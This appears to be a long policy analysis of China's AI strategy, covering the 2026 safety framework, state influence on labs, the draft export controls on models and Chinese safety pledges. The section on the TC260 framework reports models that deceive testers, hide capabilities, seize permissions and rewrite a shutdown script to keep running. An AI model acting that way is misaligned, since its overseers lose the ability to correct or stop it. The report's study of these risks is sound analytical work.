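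| AI Plus, August 2025 | Over 70% adoption by 2027, over 90% by 2030 | More computing power, data and talent | Strong emphasis | New laws, better security assessments | Not mentioned |
| Five-year plan, March 2026 | AI in every sector | "Extraordinary measures" | Praised in the premier's report that month | Risk management from development to retirement | "Explore" paths to it |
| Safety framework, September 2026 | Innovation is the first priority | Foreign export controls listed as a risk | Users can remove an open model's safeguards | AI always under human control | Not in its principles |

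The state's growth goals for AI have hardly changed since 2017, when the State Council wanted AI-related industries to be worth more than 10 trillion yuan by 2030. In March 2026 the head of the state planning commission cited the same figure for the same year, according to *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), an issue of Concordia AI's newsletter AI Safety in China.

The AI Plus targets are imprecise. According to the Shanghai government's *Initiative on AI hailed as growth catalyst* (2025), the percentages measure how widely people use "new-generation intelligent terminals and AI agents". A terminal can be a phone, and if every phone with a built-in assistant counts, China could reach 90% without much change in how people work.

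Self-reliance has become more urgent. The government's 15th Five-Year Plan calls for "extraordinary measures" to achieve "decisive breakthroughs" in chips, basic software and several other technologies, as quoted in Trivium China's *What China’s 15th Five-Year Plan says about AGI, chips, and self-reliance*. The plan doesn't specify the measures, but an article in a Party journal, published alongside it, compared them to the laws, subsidies and local-production rules that America and the European Union use to support their own chipmakers.

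The only concrete safety harms the five-year plan names are data abuse, deepfakes and privacy breaches, but it mentions AI's effect on jobs several times. The Chinese word 安全 means both safety (protection from accidents) and security (protection from enemies), according to a translator's note in CSET's *Implementation Opinions on the “AI + Manufacturing” Special Initiative*. An official or founder who promises 安全 may therefore mean protection from hackers or the state's own security as much as preventing a model from resisting its operators.

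### Does the state want AGI?

The five-year plan has one short clause on AGI, 探索通用人工智能发展路径. Trivium China translates it as "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence" and calls it the first explicit reference to AGI in a major national policy document. AI Safety in China notes an earlier, brief mention of AGI at a Politburo meeting in 2023. Both read the word "explore" as cautious, since it commits the government to no date or method.

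Translators also disagree about whether 通用人工智能 means AGI. 通用 can mean "general", as in AGI, or "general-purpose", as in a tool with many uses. The dispute began with the 2017 plan, where the term appears in a list of research topics. The Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy* translates it there as "general artificial intelligence" and treats it as evidence that the Party has always included AGI in its plans. The full translation of the plan uses "common AI". In the online discussion *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan*, one commenter argues that "general-purpose" is the better translation.

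The milder translation suits 2017 well, when most AI systems did one job, such as recognising faces, and a single system for many jobs was a reasonable research topic. It suits 2026 less well, because general-purpose models are now everywhere and the government hardly needs to explore how to get them. In the new plan, the clause also comes right after a list of advanced techniques, including agents and robots. So the planners probably meant something beyond today's models, though not necessarily AI that matches people at most intellectual work. Even if they did mean that, the clause is less than half a sentence in a document of about 140 pages.

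The 2017 plan contains a more striking ambition that is easy to miss in the argument over translation. The State Council wanted research on hybrid intelligence, in which people and machines think together, with learning and reflection that "approach or exceed human intelligence levels". Such a system would still include a person, unlike the self-training models that Tang Jie and Eddie Wu describe.

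### The safety framework

The standards committee TC260 wrote the framework under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration, China's internet regulator, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) ("AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 released"). The committee has issued a new edition every year since 2024. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) had already noted growing official concern about loss of control and the abuse of open-source models.

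TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) makes that concern more specific. The committee describes models that break rules to finish a task, take system permissions without authorisation, deceive their testers or hide what they can do. It cites reports of a model that rewrote a shutdown script to keep working, and Concordia observed the same behaviour in DeepSeek's V4 Pro. The committee also warns that AI has begun to improve itself at an accelerating rate, and that people may be unable to foresee or control the speed or direction of this improvement.

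The committee criticises open models for known weaknesses such as removable safeguards, and closed models for safeguards that are opaque, hard for outsiders to audit and impossible for users to adjust. It also wants China to help develop international norms for catastrophic AI risks.

Companies carry the main responsibility. They are supposed to build safety into every step from design to retirement, according to CNR's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026) ("what Framework 3.0 focuses on"). An official researcher told CNR that companies would assess themselves, third parties would verify the results and regulators would make spot checks. A regulator's official admitted that testing still has gaps, including in routine tests of guardrails and checks for poisoned training data.

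None of this is compulsory. In China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026), the legal scholar Wen Yuheng calls the framework a benchmark that regulators may follow when overseeing AI products. A company that ignores the framework still takes a risk, because its regulator helped produce it.

### How doctrine reaches a company

State doctrine reaches companies most directly through the law. China has had a register of algorithms since 2022, according to The News International's *Does China agrees with US AI safety fears?* (2026). Since August 2023, companies that offer chatbots to the Chinese public have also had to pass a security assessment and keep the answers in line with "core socialist values". Baidu presented Ernie Bot in March 2023 but opened it to everyone only on 31 August, after regulators had cleared it. These requirements give officials strong control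 over public chatbots' answers, but much less over models that companies use only internally, because the 2023 rules don't apply to them.

China does not seem close to passing a comprehensive AI law. AI Safety in China expects legislators to keep adding AI provisions to existing laws, as they did with the Cybersecurity Law in 2025. Leia Wang of the Carnegie Endowment told reporters that regulators shifted their focus in 2026 from the content AI generates to the actions it takes.

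Leaders also invite founders to meetings. Liang Wenfeng attended a symposium with Premier Li Qiang in January 2025 and one with Xi Jinping in February. A Reuters article carried by Fidelity, *DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng puts focus on Chinese innovation*, described a youthful Liang among grey-haired academics, officials and heads of state-owned companies, there to give his opinion on government policy. An invitation like this shows lower officials that a company is in favour, and it gives the founder more to lose by embarrassing his hosts. But it doesn't explain Liang's patriotism, because he had already said in July 2024, half a year before he met the premier, that China should stop freeriding on foreign inventions.

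State money has become more important. In AI Plus, the government emphasised state capital and encouraged patient private investment, according to Geopolitechs' *China releases AI Plus policy*. State-owned investors took a small part in DeepSeek's first outside round and a much larger one in its second. Liang still controls the company, so they can't outvote him, but he would find it awkward to ignore them.

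Being a customer gives the state less influence over DeepSeek than one might expect. ChinaTalk reports that many government bodies connected DeepSeek's models to their internal systems after R1 came out. Much of that was a fad, and an office that runs the free weights on its own machines pays DeepSeek nothing. A government contract gives officials more leverage over a company that charges for its models. Local governments also attract AI companies with funding and cheaper rent.

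Huawei allotted DeepSeek fewer of its newest chips than it sold to larger internet companies. According to ChinaTalk, Liang told his investors that those companies needed the chips more than DeepSeek did, and that he was buying them mainly to support a Chinese hardware industry. That aim matches the state's policy of self-reliance, but his explanation doesn't show that officials told him to buy the chips or decided how many he got. Liang also has a commercial reason to want a second supplier, since Washington can cut off the first.

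In March 2025 The Information reported that some DeepSeek employees could no longer travel abroad freely and that High-Flyer, Liang's hedge fund, was holding their passports. Managers may have been following government orders or anticipating them. Either way, researchers who can't go to foreign conferences have fewer chances to discuss safety with people at other labs.

Registration affects a product, while state investment may affect a company's priorities. None of the examples shows an official telling a lab to pursue AGI or how to do so.

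### Tang Jie's letter beside the official texts

Wording is another way to trace influence. Several phrases in the Chinese text of Tang's July 2026 letter resemble official ones.

| Tang's letter | Official text | How close |
|---|---|---|
| AI is a "strategic technology" that leads the future (引领未来的战略性技术) | 2017 plan: AI is "a strategic technology that will lead in the future" | Almost word for word |
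| AI must serve national strategy (服务于国家战略) | 2017 plan: "serve economic and social development, and support national security" | Same idea, different words |
| The height Zhipu reaches belongs to all humanity | Xi, 2025: "an international public good that enriches all of humanity" | Same idea, different beneficiaries |
| Frontier AI should empower (赋能) every industry | Five-year plan: a chapter on empowering (赋能) the country with digital technology | Shared vocabulary |
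| Safety comes from building and sharing in the open (共建、共享) | Safety framework: "joint governance and shared benefits" (共治共享) | Similar slogan, different claim |

The clearest borrowing is the phrase "strategic technology," which Tang uses to open his passage on openness. It makes giving away a model sound like national policy. That is partly justified, because open-source sharing has been one of the State Council's principles since 2017.

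Tang's promise to serve "national strategy" has no exact match in the 2017 plan and is broader than the purposes the State Council listed there, which include growth, better public services and defence. A company that makes this promise agrees to serve whatever the strategy later becomes. Tang says Zhipu has had this rule since its founding, which would mean it was not written just for the occasion, but he offers no early document to prove it.

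When Tang and Xi speak of all humanity, they have different people in mind. Xi next mentioned countries in the Global South, which he said China should help to build up their own technology. Tang's examples are developers and teams who can build on GLM-5.2. A small company in Nairobi would belong to both groups, but governments could achieve Xi's aim through an agreement, while Tang's requires Zhipu to keep publishing its weights.

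The resemblance is most misleading on safety. Tang argues that openness is what makes AI safe. TC260's third edition came out two months after his letter, so he can't have drawn on it. It also disagrees with him, listing removable safeguards among the weaknesses of open models. The official slogan is about countries and institutions governing AI together, which they could do with closed models too.

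Most of the official-sounding phrases are in the letter's later passages on safety, openness and why Zhipu must act now, and few are in the technical roadmap. Deleting "national strategy", "national security" and the "strategic technology" line would not change Zhipu's three peaks or its two-year research plan.

### What Tang did not take from the state

Self-evolution, the last of Tang's three peaks, is the clearest case. In the safety framework, the same process is a reason for vigilance. The 2017 plan included "autonomous learning" among its goals, but a system that learns without labelled examples is very different from one that rewrites its own code.

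Tang's definition of AGI, the sum of all human intelligence, has no evident official source either. The five-year plan contains the term but doesn't define it. He expects only superintelligence, which would come later, to surpass all of humanity, and nothing in the earlier plans points to such a step.

Tang goes against the official line in two places. Xi told the Politburo that AI should be "strongly oriented toward applications", and the five-year plan has the same emphasis. Tang writes that Zhipu will not seek short-term income from applications. He can point out that Xi also asked for more basic research, but he and Xi order their priorities differently. Tang also looks forward to fully automated companies, while the government promises to protect jobs and is counting on AI to create new ones.

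Tang supports these ideas by pointing to foreign labs such as Google DeepMind, which an official speech would be unlikely to do.

### Three explanations

The Jamestown Foundation argues that the state sets the mission. In its account, Beijing has combined AGI and wide use of AI into "a single, state-directed project" rather than choosing between them. This explains why companies as different as DeepSeek and Alibaba talk about AGI, domestic chips and cheap AI for industry together.

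The dates are weak support for the claim that officials assigned companies the mission of building AGI. Zhipu was building large models before ChatGPT existed, and Liang named AGI as his goal in 2023, but the clause in the five-year plan came only in 2026. The 2017 plan is early enough, but using it as evidence depends on the disputed translation. The plan also says that companies, not officials, should choose which technologies to pursue, and the companies have chosen differently from one another. Liang relies on text, Wu wants raw data from the physical world, and Baidu's Robin Li said in 2024 that AGI was more than ten years away. Li could hardly have dismissed the mission so casually if officials had assigned it.

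Liang's remark about government money is weak evidence against strong state control, though it is often the first that people mention. In ChinaTalk's account, he said that the government "won't give [them] a cent" if DeepSeek fails. He was telling investors not to expect a rescue, which doesn't conflict with a state fund buying shares. ChinaTalk argues that nobody should take the remark literally, given the Party's power over a small lab, and that Liang probably wanted to show that DeepSeek would manage its money carefully. That is a fair reading, but even if he meant the remark literally, a government can register a company's models, keep its staff in the country and decide which chips it may import without paying it anything.

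A second explanation is that companies borrow official language for protection. If so, they should use it most where officials are likely to read it, and it should have little effect on their technical plans. Tang's letter fits this explanation, and so does Liang's meeting with investors, which he didn't expect to become public. He hardly used the state's phrases there, apart from "historic mission", and he spoke openly about noncompliant chips. But Liang may just dislike slogans. A better comparison would look at the same man in both settings, using a private record of Tang or a speech by Liang to officials.

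The third explanation is that founders and officials share beliefs because they have learned from the same people. Tang's letter mentions Wudao, a large-model project that he says gave several hundred scientists a common view. The project was based at a government-backed institute in Beijing and was part of both the state's research system and Zhipu's history. Scientists also advise the leadership. A professor from Xi'an lectured the Politburo before Xi spoke in April 2025, and companies helped TC260 write the new safety framework. So when a founder and an official document agree, the idea may have come from the founder.

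Companies also influenced the state on open source. The State Council wrote down the principle of open source in 2017, but Baidu opened its models because of DeepSeek's success in 2025. The premier praised Chinese open models in his annual report of March 2026, when they already led the world and companies had shown that the approach worked.

Different explanations fit different parts of what the founders say. The goal of AGI most likely came from Chinese and foreign researchers, and the state, which at first tolerated it, now cautiously encourages it. The talk of national strategy looks borrowed from the state, at least in Tang's letter. State influence is strongest on domestic chips, which official policy, American export controls and the companies' own need for hardware all favor.

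A founder who publishes weights, buys from Huawei and promises to benefit humanity is doing both what the state wants and what suits the company, so it is hard to tell obedience from self-interest. The company's interests would diverge from the state's if officials asked it to keep its best model inside China, a possibility they discussed with several companies in 2026.

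## The 2026 talks on restricting foreign access to Chinese models

On 7 July 2026 Reuters reported that China's Ministry of Commerce had been meeting technology companies for about a month to discuss limits on foreign access to the country's best AI models. Alibaba, ByteDance, Zhipu (Z.ai) and officials from the state planning commission attended. The report, which The Straits Times published as *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026), relies on three unnamed people who knew about the talks. Two said the participants had discussed both closed and more open models, and that the limits might apply only to future models. One said officials had also raised two harsher ideas: making any leak or theft of AI technology an offence under the national security law, and restricting who may fund AI start-ups.

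### How the talks came about

The government had been tightening control over AI companies since the spring. In April the planning commission ordered Meta to undo its $2 billion purchase of Manus, a start-up that had Chinese founders and had moved abroad. Officials also investigated whether Manus and other start-ups that had left China had broken export law. In early June the government issued new rules on overseas deals involving Chinese investors, technology or data. According to a Straits Times headline, it also extended travel curbs to top AI staff at private companies. These measures made it harder for companies, technology and researchers to leave China but didn't stop anyone from publishing a model's weights.

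Some Chinese legal experts were already considering that step at a roundtable in May, where they proposed three tiers of rules for open-source AI. Developers of basic tools would only have to file paperwork, and more advanced technology would need a security review. The most sensitive frontier models would be barred from public release or limited to use within China. The proposal was unofficial, but a journal of the Supreme People's Court published a summary of it.

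The US Commerce Department then barred foreigners from using two American models, Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. RANE's *Beijing Explores Potential Export Restrictions on Advanced AI Models* (2026) dates the ban to 12 June. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. According to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the department's legal reasoning was new because it counted giving someone access to a model as an export. By early July the department had lifted the controls on Fable, but Mythos was available only to some trusted American organisations.

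FDD's *Beijing Grapples With Controlling Its Domestic AI Sector* (2026), a brief from a Washington policy institute, describes the Chinese discussions as mirroring the American order. The dates only partly support this, because the Manus decision and the roundtable came before 12 June, and the ministry's first meetings may have too. The American order more likely gave Chinese officials a precedent for something they were already considering.

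Mythos itself probably mattered more. Two of Reuters' sources said Chinese authorities were deeply worried that it could exploit software flaws and that Washington might use it against China. Zhou Hongyi, whose security company 360 sells to the Chinese government, said publicly that China needed its own Mythos. If a Chinese lab built such a model, officials would have reason to keep the weights private, because sharing them would give up an advantage and criminals could use them against Chinese hospitals and banks as easily as against foreign ones.

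### What the companies said in July

Tang Jie's letter to Zhipu's staff appeared four days after the Reuters report. Zhipu had taken part in the meetings, so Tang very probably knew about them when he wrote that safety comes from openness and that "a few rules" shouldn't be able to take frontier AI away. In *Zhipu's founder makes the case for open frontier AI*, Popa (2026) notes the awkward timing and suggests that Tang's own government may disagree with him. The American order was the more obvious target of the remark, but criticising Washington is also a safe way for a Chinese founder to make an argument he wants Beijing to hear.

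Around 20 May, before the meetings that Reuters described, Liang Wenfeng told investors that DeepSeek's strongest models "may" be open. News reports on 23 July said that DeepSeek was likely to keep its best models open, which made Liang seem to be joining the discussion. Because his remark came before the talks, it shows what DeepSeek planned at that time rather than how it responded to them. Reuters didn't name DeepSeek among the participants.

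Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu did not answer Reuters' questions about the talks, and none of the nine companies appears to have publicly opposed a restriction. This is weak evidence about their views, since a company that disagreed would have had good reason to tell the ministry in private.

### The October draft

The ministry did not publicly deny the July report. On 16 October, the Ministry of Commerce and the science ministry issued a draft rule (商务部, 2026) that would add 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to a catalogue of technologies that companies may not export or may export only with a licence. The Commerce Ministry's spokesperson said officials had listened to the main companies beforehand. This fits Reuters' account that meetings took place, but doesn't confirm what anyone said in them.

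The draft is much milder than the ideas reported in July. The spokesperson said most AI technology would remain free to export, and explained how the rules would apply to the ways in which Chinese companies reach foreign users:

| What a company does | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Sells access through an API (a paid connection for other software), a website or an app | Outside the controls |
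| Shares technology that is already public through open release or academic papers | Outside the controls |
| Publishes restricted AI technology as open source | Automatic licence |
| Runs a restricted model on its own cloud abroad | Automatic licence possible |
| Installs a restricted model on other servers abroad | Within the controls, so it needs a licence |
| Exports prohibited technology | Not allowed |

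The draft rules are stricter for private deals than for open releases. A company would need a licence to install a closed model on a foreign bank's servers, but would get one automatically if it published the same model's weights. This makes sense if officials mainly want to supervise commercial transfers and support open source, but less sense as protection against misuse, one of the ministry's stated reasons for the draft. The spokesperson warned that "non-state actors" might obtain dangerous AI, and open release is the easiest way for them to get it.

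The prohibited list could close this gap. According to Xinhua, it includes AI-driven technology for generating and mutating malicious code, while AI-assisted technology for finding software flaws is on the restricted list. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) also lists as prohibited the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data and of agents that serve national defence. An ordinary commercial model probably falls outside those two items. The item on malicious code is harder to apply, because a general-purpose model that is good at programming can often write malware too. Moonshot's Kimi K3, for example, once completed a simulated attack on a company network. The spokesperson didn't say whether a model like that would count as malicious-code technology. If it did, the ban could cover many of the best open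 models, but a ban on only purpose-built hacking systems would hardly affect them.

Automatic licensing also gives the state a new way to control model releases. A new model isn't public until its developer releases it, so if it contains restricted technology, the release is an export that needs a licence. For now, officials promise to grant that licence almost as soon as the developer applies. But once companies are used to applying before each release, officials could tighten the conditions without building a new system.

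### After the draft

Part of the system took effect immediately. Since 16 October, companies have had to register before transferring ownership of a listed technology abroad or licensing it for use there. They must name the recipient, the country, the intended use and the expected value. The same applies if a foreign owner takes control of the technology, so the ministry would now learn of a sale like that of Manus before it was complete. Companies must judge for themselves whether their technology is on the list.

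According to *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026), a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV announced on 22 October that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered for open release and overseas licensing. The announcement seems to have been meant as reassurance, since both companies' models were already in use around the world.

Moonshot provided a better test when it published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro less than three weeks after the draft appeared. The model was the strongest open-weight model in the world, the kind that the July discussions were about. It is unclear whether Moonshot registered or decided that it didn't have to, but the government did not stop the release.

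There is also no public evidence that any company has kept a flagship model closed because of the talks. Alibaba, Baidu and ByteDance keep some of their strongest models closed, but they began doing so before 2026, and commercial reasons are enough to explain it.

State media have presented the policy as openness. 环球时报's *美国收紧对华AI芯片限制，中国为何反而打开技术大门？* (2026) ("the US tightens AI chip curbs on China, so why is China opening its technology door?"), a 12 November commentary in the Chinese edition of Global Times, claimed that China had not answered the American blockade by building another wall. That fairly describes open releases so far, but it omits the new licences and the travel curbs. Public comments on the draft closed on 15 November, and by early December there was no sign of a final version.

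### Why the state held back

Officials had strong reasons of their own not to ban open release. China has far less computing power than America. Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* reports that the four biggest American technology companies invested at least $350 billion in AI in 2025, while their Chinese equivalents invested less than $40 billion. The foundation argues that China partly makes up for this gap by releasing models that developers around the world then improve. USCC's *Two Loops* (2026), a paper from a commission that advises the US Congress, similarly describes a Chinese strategy of winning through "ubiquitous adoption and iteration". The paper leaves open whether China prefers this strategy or adopted it because of a chip shortage, but a ban would weaken the strategy in either case.

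The American order had also just given Chinese models a selling point, because businesses that had built their software on Fable lost access overnight, and nobody can switch off a model that a business has downloaded. Fortune (2026) reported that Chinese models were popular in many developing countries for their balance of price and performance, and quoted the analyst Neil Shah, who called the order "a great move for China". If Beijing blocked the next generation of open models, foreign customers would conclude that they couldn't rely on either country for new models.

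Officials wanted foreigners to build on Chinese AI but didn't want them to have its most dangerous abilities. Doing both was easy while Chinese models were some way behind, but it will be harder if the model that developers most want to download is also the best at breaking into computers.

### What a ban would do to the companies' missions

A ban on publishing new weights would not affect the copies people already have, but those would soon be out of date. The best open models are only about three months behind the closed ones, so a user who got no new weights for a year would have a model several generations old.

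The roundtable's idea of limiting some models to domestic use would be hard to combine with open weights, because anyone in China who downloads the weights can send them abroad. To keep a model in China, its maker would have to keep it closed or give it only to companies it trusted. Chinese students and small firms would then lose free access along with foreigners. The ease of sharing weights may be why officials were interested in harsher penalties for leaks.

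The damage would vary by company. Liang could still pursue AGI as planned, since DeepSeek's researchers can use an unpublished model to help build the next one. But he would lose the outside developers he hopes will make Chinese chips easier to use, unless DeepSeek could share the weights with them privately. If the ban covered only weights, MiniMax could still serve its foreign customers online, though its promise of AI for everyone would then depend on internet access and MiniMax's prices. The ban would barely affect ByteDance, but it would badly hurt Alibaba's plan to make Qwen the "Android" of AI, because foreign developers could no longer adapt new versions for their own products.

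Zhipu would face the most direct conflict, because Tang has promised to serve both national strategy and all humanity. He would almost certainly break the second promise, since Zhipu can't operate in China against the government's orders.

### What a company could do in response

Persuading officials is the most promising option. The ministry consulted the main companies and then published a draft that favours open release. The companies' advice may have helped, though officials had enough reasons of their own to favour it anyway.

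If persuasion failed, a company could publish smaller or older models and sell access to its best one. Alibaba already does something like this. It would be a tolerable compromise for a company whose mission is to spread AI widely, as long as the open models remained good. But foreign users could not inspect or modify the best model, and the company could cut them off if Beijing told it to.

Moving abroad is no longer a realistic way for Chinese labs to avoid such restrictions. Manus tried it and faced an investigation and a blocked sale. Moonshot is instead dismantling its overseas holding structure so that it can list in Hong Kong. Even if a founder could move the company's registration, the travel curbs might keep its researchers in China.

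A company that expected a ban could also rush to release its weights before the rule took effect. This response would protect openness best, since nobody could reverse the release. It would also be the most dangerous, because the company would have an incentive to cut testing short for the models that worried officials enough to propose a ban.

An export ban is also a poor substitute for a company's own safety rules because it only restricts where a model goes, and a model too dangerous to publish would be just as dangerous in the hands of a criminal in China. DeepSeek's December 2026 policy addresses that danger more directly by requiring a documented safety margin before the company publishes a frontier model. However, the policy could make DeepSeek's motives harder to judge. If the company keeps a frontier model closed, it can cite safety, and outsiders will need to see the test results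 to know whether a ministry had more influence on the decision.

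## Chinese companies in safety pledges and dialogues

Most of the large Chinese developers had made joint promises about AI safety long before DeepSeek wrote its own policy. In December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments, a voluntary pledge with six clauses. The China AI Industry Alliance, an industry body, led the effort, and CAICT, a research institute, announced it. The industry ministry guides the alliance and includes CAICT, according to Singer, so the government at least approved of the pledge.

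The China AI Industry Alliance lists the signatories under their legal names, so some are hard to recognize. "Beijing DeepQuest" is DeepSeek, "Shanghai Xiyu" is MiniMax, and ByteDance signed through its cloud business. Alibaba, Baidu, Tencent and Zhipu also signed, bringing the total to seven of the nine main developers. The list of first signatories also includes Huawei, two state telecom operators and the face-recognition company Megvii, but not Moonshot or StepFun.

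### The Chinese pledge beside the Seoul commitments

The pledge came seven months after the Frontier AI Safety Commitments that Zhipu signed in Seoul. Some of the wording is identical, and Singer thinks the Seoul text directly inspired the Chinese one.

| Chinese pledge, December 2024 | Closest Seoul promise | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| I. Appoint a safety leader and team, set "realistic" risk baselines, take suitable precautions with open-source releases | Set thresholds for intolerable risk, and assign staff and resources | Seoul signatories must explain their thresholds and give examples |
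| II. Test models before each release or update, including how they perform in fields such as medicine and law | Assess severe risks before release and, where appropriate, before and during training | Chinese tests centre on reliability, Seoul tests on severe harm |
| III. Guard training data against tampering, and encrypt users' data | None | Only in the Chinese pledge |
| IV. Test computer systems for weaknesses and plan for emergencies | Protect unreleased model weights from hackers and insiders | The Chinese pledge does not mention weights |
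| V. Disclose safety measures and each model's abilities, limits and risks | Publish a safety framework by the Paris summit, and explain what part outsiders play | No required document or deadline in the Chinese pledge |
| VI. Research frontier risks, including "uncontrollable elements" in agents and robots | Research risks to society and improve risk assessment | Similar |
| None | Continue only if the remaining risk is below the threshold; otherwise do not develop or deploy the model | Only in the Seoul text |

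The difference in the last row matters most. Suppose a new model gives accurate legal and medical answers, but tests show it can also shut down a power company's control systems by itself. A Seoul signatory that considers this intolerable has to fix the problem or give up the model. A company that signed only the Chinese pledge needs a procedure for handling the risk, but it could follow that procedure, mention the danger in the model's documentation and still publish the weights.

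No clause covers what happens when a model exceeds the "baseline", though a baseline could in principle work like a threshold. The Chinese phrase translated as "realistic" is also closer to "suited to actual needs", which leaves the company to decide what it needs. Singer describes both pledges as including tests for severe threats, which fits the Seoul text better because the Chinese signatories did not mention weapons or cyberattacks by AI.

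The Chinese pledge is stronger than the Seoul text in some places. Its signatories promised to protect users' data and to take precautions when they release models openly. The Seoul text does not cover open release, although its signatories included Meta, then the leading American publisher of open weights.

Singer suggests that red lines were left out because the government wanted to show that it embraced AI after its crackdown on technology companies had hurt confidence. This is plausible for 2024, but it explains less about 2026, when DeepSeek published a policy with a red line and met no visible official resistance.

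The organisers in Seoul had approached Chinese companies before the summit, but most of them did not sign there. Singer sees a pattern in which China launches its own version of an idea before joining the international one. In 2023, it announced a Global AI Governance Initiative two weeks before signing the Bletchley Declaration, a British-led statement on AI risks. Singer hoped that more Chinese companies would join the Seoul commitments before the Paris summit. Two companies, MiniMax and 01.AI, did so, and both had already signed the Chinese pledge.

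In 2019 and 2020, the alliance's working groups wrote recommendations and an industry pledge that became the basis for Chinese rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. A company might therefore sign a pledge to get used to requirements it expects to become law.

### The 2025 revision

CAICT presented a new version of the commitments in Shanghai on 26 July 2025, together with Tsinghua University, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and a state institute for the electronics industry. This version, CnAISDA's *China Artificial Intelligence Security and Safety Commitments Framework* (2025), has seven commitments. In the newly added one, companies promise to join international discussions of AI safety, share what they have learned about managing risks and help people acquire AI skills.

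The sixth commitment also changed. Companies now promise to assess how people could abuse AI in frontier fields and to prevent abuse in high-risk situations, but the revision drops the earlier reference to "uncontrollable elements" in agents and robots. Its wording is therefore stronger on misuse and weaker on loss of control. It still has no thresholds and no promise to stop.

CAICT said it would use disclosure and testing to get companies to carry out the commitments. Signing them does not show how much the companies have published since then.

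### Where Chinese developers meet foreign ones

Companies are most visible at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference, held in Shanghai every July, but their leaders seldom go there to discuss safety. Baidu's Robin Li used the 2024 conference to urge companies to build applications, and MiniMax's Yan Junjie spoke in 2025 about who would get to use AI. The 2025 session at which CAICT presented the revised pledge featured four Turing Award winners, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. In its account of the session, CAICT names officials, scientists and research institutes, but no speaker from an AI company.

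The government also uses the conference for diplomacy. On 17 July 2026 the state planning commission and other departments issued a plan there for international cooperation on data, computing power and open-source AI, according to the Shanghai government's *China to step up global cooperation on AI* (2026). A second plan, on ethics, calls for countries to sort AI risks into categories and tiers, according to Xinhua's *China releases action plan on international AI ethics governance* (2026).

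The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), a network led by research institutions, hosted the 2025 safety session. Companies sign the CnAISDA pledge, but CAICT and the universities speak for the association.

The International Dialogues on AI Safety are mainly for academics. Senior Chinese and Western scientists meet there and issue joint statements on dangers they think governments and developers should prevent. The Safe AI Forum, the non-profit behind the dialogues, also publishes research by authors from both sides. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) discusses how each country could check that the other was keeping its promises. It aims to turn broad goals into verifiable claims and considers three ways of doing so, based on oversight, proofs and infrastructure.

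Nobody can check a promise to "develop AI responsibly", but a promise to report every training run above a certain size is much easier to check because such a run needs thousands of chips and a lot of electricity. According to the paper's abstract, the methods vary in maturity and need more testing with industry and public authorities.

Concordia AI, the Beijing group that DeepSeek paid to test V4 Pro, works as a go-between. It publishes regular reviews of Chinese regulation, research and company practice, such as *AI Safety in China* (2025). In October 2026 its delegation briefed employees, including technical staff, at OpenAI's San Francisco headquarters and met technology companies in New York and Washington, according to *Chinese AI Safety Group Visits Bay Area to Discuss Risks* (Maxwell, 2026), a summary of a Politico report. Google DeepMind has joined discussions that Concordia hosted.

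Kwan Yee Ng, who runs Concordia's international work, said the American researchers most wanted to know whether China would slow down if America did, and how seriously Chinese companies took the risks. These are questions for company leaders such as Liang Wenfeng or Tang Jie. Concordia knows the Chinese companies well but can't make commitments for them.

### The call to slow down

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay arguing that the leading labs must improve their models more slowly. Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman quickly backed him. Amodei wrote that slowing AI development worldwide would require cooperation with China. He also warned that a Chinese lead would be a grave danger and asked the US government to keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China.

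Chinese officials answered two days later. Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said all parties should work together, and that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance (Associated Press, *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development*, ABC News, 2026). The Commerce Ministry went further and called the essay proof that America was pursuing "technological hegemony in AI". Stan (2026) points out in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* that the ministry was treating one executive's personal essay as if it were White House policy. At the time, President Trump was playing down calls to slow AI development, saying that "whoever wins AI, wins".

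None of the nine main developers appears to have answered Amodei publicly. The clearest reply from a company came from Xu Zhijun, rotating chairman of Huawei, which makes AI chips and has its own models. *美国巨头们呼吁放缓AI开发* ("American giants call for slowing AI development"; 快科技, 2026) reported that Xu thought people in the Chinese market probably felt AI's risks much less strongly than Americans in the industry did. He said Chinese developers should catch up first, and that once their models were good enough, they would notice the same dangers and reach the same judgement as the American labs.

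Chinese labs can learn about danger from other people's test results, though Xu assumes a company can learn about it only from its own models. British and American testers, for example, had already watched Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese lab Moonshot, complete a simulated attack on a company network. The best Chinese models are also only about three months behind the best American ones on general benchmarks, so by Xu's reasoning the time for caution should come soon. Huawei also has a commercial interest in Chinese labs hurrying to catch up, because labs that do so need more chips.

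Zhipu continued its work on recursive self-improvement without slowing down. It had just raised 33.5 billion yuan, 60% of it for this work, according to 凤凰网's *唐杰发文：智谱实现了RSI的最小循环* (2026) ("Tang Jie posts that Zhipu has achieved the smallest loop of recursive self-improvement"). That 60% is about 20 billion yuan, twice the "ten billion" that Tang pledged in July for interpretability, if he meant yuan. The company planned to train its next GLM model in environments that the previous GLM had built. Tang said people still set the goals and review every high-risk change.

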